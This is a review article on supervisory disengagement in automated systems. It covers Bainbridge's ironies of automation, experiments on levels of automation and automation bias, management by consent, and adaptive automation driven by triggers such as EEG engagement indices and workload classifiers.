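# Adaptive automation and function allocation as remedies for supervisory disengagement

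## How supervisors of automation become disengaged

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person watches it, adjusts its settings and takes over when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described this arrangement in 1978. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do the operators of power stations and chemical plants, and a reviewer who checks an AI system's decisions has a related job. People who watch automation instead of doing the task tend to become less attentive, less aware and less practised, a decline called supervisory disengagement. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have proposed many remedies, including new divisions of work between person and machine, regular spells of manual operation, better alarms, checks that the supervisor is awake, and even deliberate faults.

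Air France Flight 447 is a standard case. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots knew it had disconnected and took the controls, but they put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise the stall in time. All 228 people on board died. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, cite the crash as an example of the harm that can result when automation, or a sensor it depends on, fails and a person has to intervene.

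### Attention, awareness and skill

Disengagement covers losses of different kinds, and a design that repairs one of them may do nothing for another.

Complacency means checking automation less often than its actual reliability warrants, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. A supervisor who glances once an hour at a controller that fails once in ten years may be checking often enough and will still miss a failure now and then.

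In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Hancock and colleagues trace the loss of the first two to separate causes. Complacent supervisors fail to perceive what is happening because they do not look. Other supervisors may look and still not understand, because people remember actions that they worked out themselves better than actions that a machine chose for them (the generation effect), so telling them to look harder would probably not help much.

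Manual skill also fades without use. A remedy for lost skill, attention or awareness of the situation can leave the other two problems unsolved. An alarm can regain a supervisor's attention within a second but leave them unaware of what has happened. Simulator practice refreshes a pilot's handling skills but doesn't help the pilot understand the current flight. A better display might provide that understanding, but the pilot's manual skill would still fade.

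Any of these losses can produce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has not been taking part in a task intervenes slowly or poorly. The word "loop" is ambiguous, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distinguish two kinds. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. An information loop only keeps a person informed. They interpret the early research on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly about information. A supervisor can, in principle, leave the control loop and stay informed, and any remedy that leaves the machine in charge depends on that possibility. Wilson and colleagues object to "human in the loop" as a reassurance about AI decision systems because the phrase does not specify what the person sees or can change.

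### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation itself causes these losses comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but designers also make errors, and they can only automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe designers who, at worst, still automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective and leave the rest to people by default.

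Automation leaves operators mostly to monitor it and take over from it. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

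Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom theory alone cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the supervisors of her day, who had been manual operators, were relying on skills that their successors could never acquire. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, which she called working storage. It consists of the operator's own recent predictions and decisions, ready for use, rather than raw readings. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build it up. A supervisor who has to act within a minute does not have time to do this and must act on very little information.

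Bainbridge thought monitoring was impossible, though it looks like the easier part of the operator's job. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, but someone must still notice when the alarm system fails, and that person has the same difficulty sustaining attention. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for a drifting variable until the drift is too large to correct.

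Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a logical difficulty with supervision as well as a psychological one. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, considering more dimensions and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was given the job because human judgement was inadequate, the supervisor has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

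Bainbridge suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training people. She listed several remedies that recur in later research, including a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, systems that fail obviously, and alarms on the alarms. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends that complaint to the whole discipline, arguing that its practitioners tend to treat variable human performance as a liability, yet few of their own solutions, including training and procedures, would work without it.

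Bainbridge's paper combines other people's studies with reasoning and anecdotes, and reports no experiment of her own. In one anecdote, managers had to be present during the night shift at an automated plant, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The paper gives good reasons to expect disengagement but little evidence of how large the effect is. Its half-hour limit on attention is the least reliable guide to real control rooms, because it concerns watching a source on which very little happens, and most supervisors have other things to do.

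### Complacency as a division of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. On this account, an operator can be complacent without being bored, drowsy or lazy. A pilot who neglects a manual task sees the consequences at once, but when a pilot neglects a reliable automatic system, usually nothing happens for a very long time. The pilot's attention therefore moves to the manual work. This is sensible up to a point, but it becomes complacency when the pilot checks the automatic system less than its reliability justifies.

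The same review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey saw an overlapping process in automation bias, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss problems it did not flag or follow its wrong advice. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Christopher Wickens, in his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, is more hopeful about training. He suggests that teaching people to expect the unexpected and to understand the automation's logic may reduce the harm from a failure. The two positions are compatible if training improves how people respond to a failure they have noticed but does not make them more likely to notice it.

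Bainbridge's account and the attentional one imply different remedies. If supervisors disengage because nothing happens, the obvious remedy is to give them something to do. If they disengage because other things compete for their attention, extra work could make their monitoring worse, unless it directs their eyes back to the automated process. Both accounts may hold, but for different jobs or different hours of a shift. "Keep the human busy" is therefore too crude a design rule, because the choice of task matters a good deal.

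### Who does what, and whether it changes

Function allocation is deciding which parts of a job the human does and which the machine does. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts gave designers an early tool for this, a list of what people do better and what machines do better. Designers who follow it give the person work that needs judgement and improvisation, and give the machine work that needs speed and repetition. Bainbridge, drawing on other critics, objected that such a list ignores how person and computer fit together and how the person is to stay skilled and motivated. The objection is fundamental because people start to get worse at a task once a machine does it, which changes the abilities that the designer compared.

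The choice also need not be all or nothing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split work into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different extent:

- acquiring information, as when sensors collect temperatures across a chemical plant;
- analysing it, as when software predicts that a vessel will overheat;
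- selecting a decision, as when the software recommends opening a valve;
- implementing the action, as when the system opens the valve.

They proposed judging any such design mainly by how it affects the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

The stages also help define the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task is automated. The degree is higher when the machine has more authority and when it works at later stages between sensing and acting. A higher degree generally improves routine performance but often worsens the human response to a failure. Researchers dispute how well the scheme describes real work. In a response to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems,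 and that researchers should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real operating environments. Results from simplified laboratory tasks should therefore be applied to control rooms with caution.

In static automation, the division of work between person and machine stays fixed during operation. In adaptive automation the system changes the division, and in adaptable automation the operator does. Some writers call both of the changing kinds adaptive; Hancock and colleagues call them system-based and user-based adaptation. The idea of changing the division during operation goes back at least to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and researchers developed it in earnest from the mid-1980s. O'Hara and Higgins note that its advocates present it as a remedy for complacency, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill.

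Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse that shows how adaptive automation works. The computer took over decision making when one task was waiting if the operator was controlling the process manually, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was controlling it. The event or measurement that changes the division of work between operator and computer is called the trigger, and the value at which the change happens is called the invoking threshold. In this experiment, the trigger was the length of the queue, and the threshold was one or three tasks.

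Shifting tasks between operator and computer during work creates problems that a fixed division avoids. Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young's observation that operators need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. She also cites Enstrom and Rouse, who insisted that people must know which tasks the computer is handling at any time and how. Otherwise, the same confusion arises as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

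### What a remedy has to beat

The choice of comparison can decide the result of a study of adaptive automation. If adaptive automation outperforms full manual control, or a system that leaves the person nothing to do but watch, the benefit may come entirely from a sensible division of work rather than from changing that division during the task. The fair comparison is with good static automation that has displays and alarms of the same quality and, where possible, gives the person the same total amount of work.

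Research on human-AI decisions shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better alone, adding the person lowered performance. Some of the same combinations could look successful when compared with a weaker baseline, such as the person working alone.

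Routine performance is easy to score, but in a highly automated system the score mostly reflects the machine. If automation handles 999 of every 1,000 events correctly, the success rate is 99.9% even when the supervisor pays no attention, and a perfect supervisor adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Studies therefore need to measure separately whether the supervisor noticed the failure, how long that took, and how well they then did the task by hand, which is called return-to-manual performance. The first failure is probably the most informative, since someone who has just seen one will be looking for the next. Studies should also measure how well the supervisor monitors other tasks, because closer attention to one system may leave less for another.

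## Fixed divisions of work that leave the human a part

The simplest remedy for disengagement is to automate less. A designer can permanently leave the operator some work that a machine could do, so that the operator has a reason to keep following the process. This is still static automation, and the difficulty is choosing which work to leave. In one proposal, the person and the machine share most of the job at an intermediate level of automation. In another, sensing and analysis are heavily automated, but the person still makes the decision, or at least takes the final action.

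### Intermediate levels

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assign each function to the human, the computer or both, which gives ten levels from manual control to full automation. In batch processing, the person generates and selects the options and the computer implements the choice. In a "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the person can only select among them. Under supervisory control, one level below full automation, the person shares only the monitoring with the computer.

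Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students try these levels in a game. Coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. More boxes appeared than anyone could clear, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials the computer handed back full control for a minute at a time to imitate a failure, and in others the game froze while students answered questions about what was happening. The best level depended on the measure. Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their decisions, and with fewer when it also helped to devise the strategy. However, the most boxes reached the centre under manual control, and more automation generally reduced that number.

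*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people had particular trouble returning to manual work after using aids that carried out actions for them.

To study why people recover badly when automation fails, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants an expert system for a navigation task and then made it fail. Participants who had lost situation awareness also took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving answers, and they found that keeping more control moderated the loss. But a nominal share of control was not enough. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the greatest loss in that experiment occurred with a "consensual" expert system,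 which resembled an aid that acts once the operator agrees.

Some evidence also counts against intermediate levels of automation. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2001) studied fault management in simulated spaceflight in *The effects of level of automation on the out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity*, and Lorenz and colleagues (2002) then reported an unexpected result. They compared a medium-level aid, which diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, with a high-level aid, which also made the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. When the aid broke down, fault finding slowed more for operators who had used the medium-level aid. Operators who did not have to carry out repairs had used the spare time to examine the faults. Manzey and colleagues think the comparison is hard to interpret because only the veto group had a fixed time window and because practice effects were strong. The result still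 suggests that making repairs manually can take attention away from understanding the faults.

### Leaving the decision to the person

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, use a four-stage model of automation to recommend high automation of information gathering and analysis but only moderate automation of decisions, unless the machine is perfectly reliable. People given organised information still have to weigh the options, but they may stop looking for alternatives if the machine gives them a recommendation.

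Their main evidence is a battlefield simulation that Rovira and others published in 2007. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with data such as distances, and left the choice open. Of the other three, one ranked all the pairings, one offered the best three and one named the single best. These three improved accuracy more than the list did when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three and not with the list. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had more reason to rely on the better aid.

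Pilots showed a milder version of the pattern in a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise. One aid showed pilots where ice was forming on the aircraft, and another also recommended what to do. When either aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and their performance fell further with the aid that gave recommendations.

These results don't show that leaving decisions to people is always better. Suppose an aid's recommendations are right in a share *p* of cases and, compared with plain information, bring a gain *g* when right and a loss *l* when wrong. Recommendations then help on average if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*. At 80% reliability, the gain only has to exceed a quarter of the loss, and at 99%, about a hundredth. But *l* can grow with *p*, since people check a reliable aid less. In missile defence or air traffic control, *l*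 may also be so large that the average is a poor basis for choosing.

Some designers also automate the decision and leave only the last action to a person. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which automates sensing, analysis and the choice of action to a fairly high degree but keeps execution under human control. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some experimental support for this approach. Participants flew a simulated mission in which they tracked, monitored and targeted at the same time. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets and they released the weapons themselves than when the computer did all the targeting. Keeping a small part of the targeting apparently did not take too much attention away from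 their other tasks.

### Wrong advice and missing automation

An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by stopping altogether. Manzey and colleagues tested both with 56 engineering students, in groups of fourteen. The students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which ran itself until something such as a valve or sensor broke. They then had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute that the repair took. One group had no aid. The other three had aids that did progressively more:

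- one diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student;
- one diagnosed the fault and listed the necessary actions, which the student carried out;
- one did all of this and also carried out the actions, once the student had confirmed them.

All the students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In between, the aids gave eighteen correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The experimenters had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check the diagnoses.

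Six of the fourteen students with the simplest aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did seven with the middle one and five with the most automated one. Without an aid, only one student in fourteen got that fault wrong. The aids did not differ significantly, although groups this small could have hidden a moderate difference. These results seem to conflict with the battlefield experiment, in which plain information did little harm, but even the simplest of Manzey's aids named a specific fault, while the battlefield list left the answer open. The harm may depend on whether the machine gives a specific answer, even if designers describe that answer as analysis and not as a decision.

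Of the eighteen students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. Their second experiment, with 88 students, suggested that people make this mistake because they check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the contradicting data without processing it.

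The results were different when students lost the aid altogether in the last block. Those who had been carrying out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. There was no such difference in diagnosis. Leaving the action to the person therefore protected the skill of acting, at least over one day, but did not protect anyone from a bad diagnosis. Most of the loss came from missed practice, since the other groups were still improving.

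### Is there a general trade-off?

In 2014 a group that included Manzey and Wickens combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the group ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every increase goes with a worse one, and near zero if there is no consistent direction.

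Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased, with an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Return-to-manual performance tended to fall, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments, and so did situation awareness, with an average of −0.29. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a tall tree falls further than a short one. The group found no safe medium level of automation, as each increase seemed to add some risk. This counts against the simple advice to choose a medium level.

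The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that selected actions, where the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual. Only two of the six measured return to manual. These were the life-support experiment described above and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, from the same university in Berlin. A tau of −0.90 means that the results nearly always went in the same direction, but the drop itself could be small because tau uses only ranks. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

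Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the trade-off in 2020 after they did not find it in realistic nuclear control-room work, a result that fits their doubts about laboratory models. Wickens, Manzey and others replied that the experiment had shown no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which is a prediction about what happens after automation fails. A fair test needs automation that helps operators, works well long enough for them to come to rely on it, and then fails. Such tests are difficult to run with professional crews, who are scarce and may expect trouble whenever they enter a simulator. The trade-off is well supported for novices in laboratory tasks, but its size in a real control room is still unknown.

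Sidney Dekker and David Woods had made a more basic objection in 2002. They argued that moving a function from person to machine changes the rest of the person's job and creates new demands, often ones the designer did not foresee. For example, the aid gave the students in Berlin the new task of judging its diagnosis, and many who could find the fault by themselves failed at this task. For Dekker and Woods, the useful question is how people and machines can work together, which a list of who does what leaves mostly unanswered. The degree of automation is still a useful measure, but two designs with the same degree can give the operator very different work.

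### Management by consent

In management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The arrangement appeals to designers because it keeps most of automation's labour savings while letting the person make the final decision.

NuScale Power, which designs small nuclear reactors, planned to share many tasks between operators and automation. O'Hara and Higgins visited the company in 2016, before the design was complete. NuScale intended to run up to twelve reactors from one control room with a minimum crew of six licensed operators, and a crew that small could manage the workload only with extensive automation. To keep the operators involved, the designers divided reactor start-up into several automated sequences, with a checkpoint after each. At each checkpoint, the operators verify that the sequence has run correctly and that the start-up is progressing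 normally, then start the next sequence themselves. For boron, which absorbs neutrons in the reactor's coolant, the automation monitors the concentration and recommends changes, which the operator can accept, modify or reject. NuScale also planned for operators to do some automated tasks by hand from time to time. O'Hara and Higgins believe that sharing the work in this way helps keep operators aware, but they give no measurements to support this.

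The Berlin experiment gives some reason for doubt, since its most automated aid also worked by consent. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, yet students took about 21 seconds to order a repair when they only had to confirm the aid's plan, and about 28 seconds with the other aids. Students with the consent-based aid also did less checking on the most complex faults, where they had to try a control action and see what happened as well as read the displays. The checks they skipped were mostly these trial actions. They did not accept the wrong diagnosis more often than the others, so the quicker approvals did no measurable harm on that one occasion.

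People seem most likely to start approving by reflex when approval finishes the task, checking takes effort and the machine is almost always right. By that standard, the boron recommendations and the approval prompts of AI agents are at greater risk than the start-up checkpoints, because such requests can come often and each takes only a click to answer. Start-up checkpoints come at natural pauses, and operators have to establish the state of the plant before they go on. Even there, after a few hundred uneventful start-ups, operators might do no more than glance at a green light. To detect reflexive approval, a plant could record how long operators take to approve each step and which displays they open beforehand, but the display record would not have caught the eleven students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

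## Triggers and thresholds for reallocating tasks automatically

A fixed division of work suits the workload its designer expected. But a pilot may be barely attentive an hour before an approach and overloaded during it, with the same allocation in both cases. Adaptive automation uses a feedback loop to adjust the allocation as conditions change. The system measures something about the operator or the task, uses the measurement to estimate how the operator is doing, and compares the estimate with an invoking threshold. When the estimate crosses the threshold, the system passes a task to the machine or back to the person, displays the change, and measures again. Each reallocation affects the next measurement, because a pilot who has just taken back the steering is busier than before.

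William Rouse, the engineer who ran the 1979 queue experiment with Chu, proposed in 1977 that tasks should move according to the operator's momentary workload. In 1988 he set out conditions for such a system. The aid should help more when performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and it should become simpler to interact with as demands rise. The aid would probably have to start the change itself, since an overloaded operator has little attention left for requesting help. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, quote these conditions but note that Rouse's 1977 proposal gave no specific values at which tasks should be reallocated. In 1992 Parasuraman and others, in a report for the U.S. Navy, sorted the possible triggers into categories that researchers still use.

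Designers also have to specify when a reallocation ends. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that most discussion concerns when automation engages, although pilots have had accidents after an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly. O'Hara and Higgins report that operators often do not know that the mode has changed, so the display matters too.

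### What can serve as a trigger

The families differ in what they detect, how soon they act and how they go wrong.

| Trigger | What it detects | When it acts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event, such as an engine fire | A situation that usually changes the workload | At the event | Ignores how this operator is coping; misses events nobody listed |
| Task load, such as the number of targets on a screen | The amount of work waiting | As the work arrives | Treats experts and beginners alike |
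| Performance | Mistakes or slow responses | After performance has dropped | Confuses overload with inattention |
| Operator model | A gap between expected and actual behaviour | Before a mistake, if the model predicts well | Misreads an unusual but sensible strategy |
| Physiology | Bodily signs of effort or alertness | Within seconds, if the signal is clear | Reacts to speech, emotion or movement |
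| Hybrid | A combination of the above | Depends on how the signals are combined | Misses more if all must agree; reacts needlessly if one is enough |

Critical events are the easiest trigger to build and to fit into existing procedures, but designers can use them either to hand work to the automation or to return it to the operators. In one 1985 design for electronic warfare, an emergency activated the automation. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, by contrast, the system that automates normal operations reverts to manual when the reactor or turbine shuts down suddenly, according to O'Hara and Higgins, which may return work to the operators just when they are busiest.

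Performance triggers can help even though they act only after performance has dropped. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser in which students supervised several unmanned vehicles and watched a map for changes. When a student's detection of changes fell below a set level, the system began to recognise targets automatically. Students with this adaptive aid noticed more changes and reported less workload than students with a static version, but their situation awareness was no better. In *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, Prinzel (2003) cites Mark Scerbo's objection that such a system would be "entirely reactive". The delay does little harm in a laboratory map task, but a pilot's first missed warning may cause the accident that the trigger was supposed to prevent.

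A poor score on a secondary task can have more than one cause. In a 2005 experiment by Kaber and others, students handled simulated air traffic and watched a gauge whenever they had attention to spare. The system treated poor gauge monitoring as a sign of high workload and automated part of the traffic task. That was reasonable in a busy simulation, but a student who ignored the gauge out of boredom would have received the same help and had even less to do. The system should instead hand work back to a bored supervisor.

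Performance triggers are also hard to apply to supervisors, who do little that a computer can score. An operator may watch a stable plant for an hour without touching a control, and the record would look the same if the operator were asleep. Physiological triggers appeal to researchers mainly because they don't require the operator to act.

### The NASA engagement index

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built the best-known physiological loop at NASA. It used the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. The ones that matter here are theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta power often rises with arousal, while theta tends to be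 stronger when attention is low. Of the candidate formulas that Pope and colleagues tried, this one worked best:

engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose beta makes up 20% of total power, alpha 30% and theta 20%. The index is then 20 ÷ (30 + 20), or 0.4. If the person grows drowsy and the shares become 15%, 35% and 25%, it falls to 0.25.

The loop used the index to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic modes. In this task, a person steers a drifting marker back to the centre of a screen. Under negative feedback, the person took over the task when their engagement fell, and the computer took over when it rose. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so the computer took over when engagement fell.

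Positive feedback would not be used in a cockpit, but it helps test the index. If manual tracking raises the index, negative feedback should produce frequent switches, because the index rises when the person takes over, which returns the task to the computer, and then falls, which returns it to the person. Positive feedback should produce long spells in one mode, because manual work raises the index and a rising index keeps the task manual. An index unrelated to the task would produce about the same number of switches under both rules. Pope and colleagues therefore judged each formula by how clearly it produced stable behaviour under negative feedback and unstable behaviour under positive feedback.

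Their study had only six participants. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36 students, twelve for each of three formulas. Only the formula above consistently produced more switches under negative feedback, and the difference lasted through three 16-minute trials. Tracking error was also slightly lower under negative feedback, averaging 11.07 against 12.03, though Freeman had tracking scores for only half the students.

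The comparison shows that the task mode affects the index, but not that the index measures engagement. Manual tracking also involves moving a joystick and following a marker with the eyes, and either might change the signal. The tracking result does not show that the loop switched modes at good moments. Freeman could score tracking only during manual periods, which differed in timing and length between the two rules, and people might track better in short periods.

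### Does it matter when the task changes hands?

Prinzel and colleagues tested that possibility with 36 participants in three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched the tracking task between manual and automatic under negative feedback. Each person in the second group was "yoked" to someone in the first and received the same sequence of switches, regardless of their own EEG. The third group received random sequences with a similar pattern. The timing of the switches therefore depended on the person's own state only in the first group.

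The first group tracked more accurately than the other two and rated its workload lower. Its members also had larger brain responses to tones in a secondary listening task, which may mean they had more attention to spare. This is good evidence that timing can matter, at least for a simple task over a short session.

The NRC review attributes an experiment of this design to "Sebok et al. (2003)", which is missing from its reference list. The experiment is almost certainly the one by Prinzel and colleagues. It began as Prinzel's doctoral dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998), which appears to be the basis of a journal article, *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003). Readers should not count these citations as independent support.

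A later study from the same research group found much less. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave students a busier simulation that added fuel management and monitoring of an automated system to the tracking task. They again used yoked partners and analysed data from 36 students. The EEG group did not differ significantly from its partners in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or reported workload, and its average tracking error was slightly higher.

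One exception was that students who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to automation recalled the readings on surrounding gauges better when their own EEG drove the switching. This kind of switching may help the people most likely to stop looking, but the result was one interaction among many tests, in groups of roughly nine, and it needs replication. Recall of gauge readings also measures only the first level of situation awareness.

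Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task*, reported a larger benefit in a more realistic task. Participants controlled four simulated drones while finding and identifying targets. When EEG, heart and eye signals together indicated high workload, the system slowed the targets and made messages about the vehicles easier to access. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at 50%, but the only comparison they describe is with an unaided condition, and almost anyone would do better with slower targets, whatever triggered the slowing. The result shows that a physiological loop can run in real time and help operators. To show that the physiological signals improved the timing of that help, the experiment would have needed a group that received the same help on a yoked or random schedule.

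### Keeping the loop from chattering

Physiological signals fluctuate from second to second, so small changes near a threshold can repeatedly switch a whole task between the operator and the automation. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. Wilson and Russell warned that changing allocations too fast may interfere with the work.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an engagement index runs from 2 to 20, the system reads it every two seconds, and the threshold is 8. At 8 or above, the computer has the task; below 8, the person has it. An operator whose engagement is steady at about 8 might produce these readings:

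8.3, 7.8, 8.2, 7.7, 7.9, 8.4, 7.6, 8.1, 7.9, 8.2

The task changes hands eight times in 18 seconds, although nothing important has happened to the operator.

The usual solution is two thresholds. The system returns the task to the person only when the index falls below 7, takes it away only when the index rises above 9, and changes nothing in between. With this rule, none of the ten readings causes a switch. Suppose the operator then does lose interest and the index drops to 6.8. The system returns the task, and tracking manually raises the next two readings to 8.6 and 9.2. With two thresholds alone, the system would take the task away again after four seconds.

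A minimum dwell time prevents this by holding each new allocation for a set period. If the period is 30 seconds, the task can change hands at most about twice a minute. The complete rule for this example is:

- if the last switch was less than 30 seconds ago, change nothing;
- otherwise, give the task to the person if the index is below 7;
- otherwise, give it to the computer if the index is above 9;
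- otherwise, change nothing.

A wide gap between the thresholds leaves some real lapses untreated, and a long dwell time can keep an overloaded operator on a task they can no longer manage. A designer can reduce the second risk by letting emergencies override the dwell time, or by making it longer when the computer has control than when the operator does, provided the operator is able to take over.

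Averaging also steadies the index, but delays its response. Bailey and colleagues computed their index over the last 20 seconds and updated it every two, so consecutive readings shared 18 seconds of data. If engagement drops suddenly, a 20-second average takes about ten seconds to fall halfway to the new level. How much averaging to use depends on how quickly the process can become dangerous.

Even with this averaging, periods of automatic control in their experiment lasted only about ten seconds. That is probably long enough to pick up a joystick, but Bainbridge observed that building up a picture of a whole plant takes far longer, so a useful dwell time in process control might have to be many minutes.

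The reference point for the threshold also matters. Freeman's system followed the slope of the index and ignored its level, so it would have taken the task away from a very disengaged operator whose index rose from 3 to 4. Freeman suggested testing absolute levels instead. Bailey and colleagues first measured each student's average index during 20 minutes of practice, which gives each person their own baseline. But a baseline taken when an operator is fresh may not suit the same operator at the end of a night shift.

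Designers of performance triggers face a similar choice about which tasks to count. In 2014, Miller, Miller and Calhoun compared two ways of scoring drone operators' performance, one that treated all tasks equally and one that weighted them by priority and frequency. Performance and workload did not differ significantly, but participants preferred the weighted score and found the changes it triggered less disruptive.

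### How well classifiers work on new people

Newer systems usually replace a single formula with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to recognise states such as low and high workload. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies from 2015 to mid-2025. Classifiers were right 85.6% of the time on average when trained and tested on the same people, and 80.3% when tested on people they had not learned from.

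The loss of five percentage points is uncertain because the averages come from different sets of studies, 44 for the same people and only 13 for new ones. The best result with new people, 98.7%, came from ten men doing a simple memory task. Changing the task can reduce accuracy more than changing the person. One classifier in the review scored 95.3% when the difficulty stayed the same, 72.2% when it changed, and 53.8% on a different task. If the classifier had only two answers to choose from, 53.8% is little better than chance.

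Even a high score depends on what the researchers counted as correct. In 41 of the 75 studies, the "true" workload came from objective labels, such as the difficulty level the experimenter set or the participant's performance. A classifier trained on difficulty levels learns to separate easy conditions from hard ones. In an easy condition, a relaxed expert and a person whose mind has wandered are both labelled "low workload", but only the second needs an intervention. Another 21 studies relied on participants' own ratings, usually given after the task, which cannot track changes from moment to moment.

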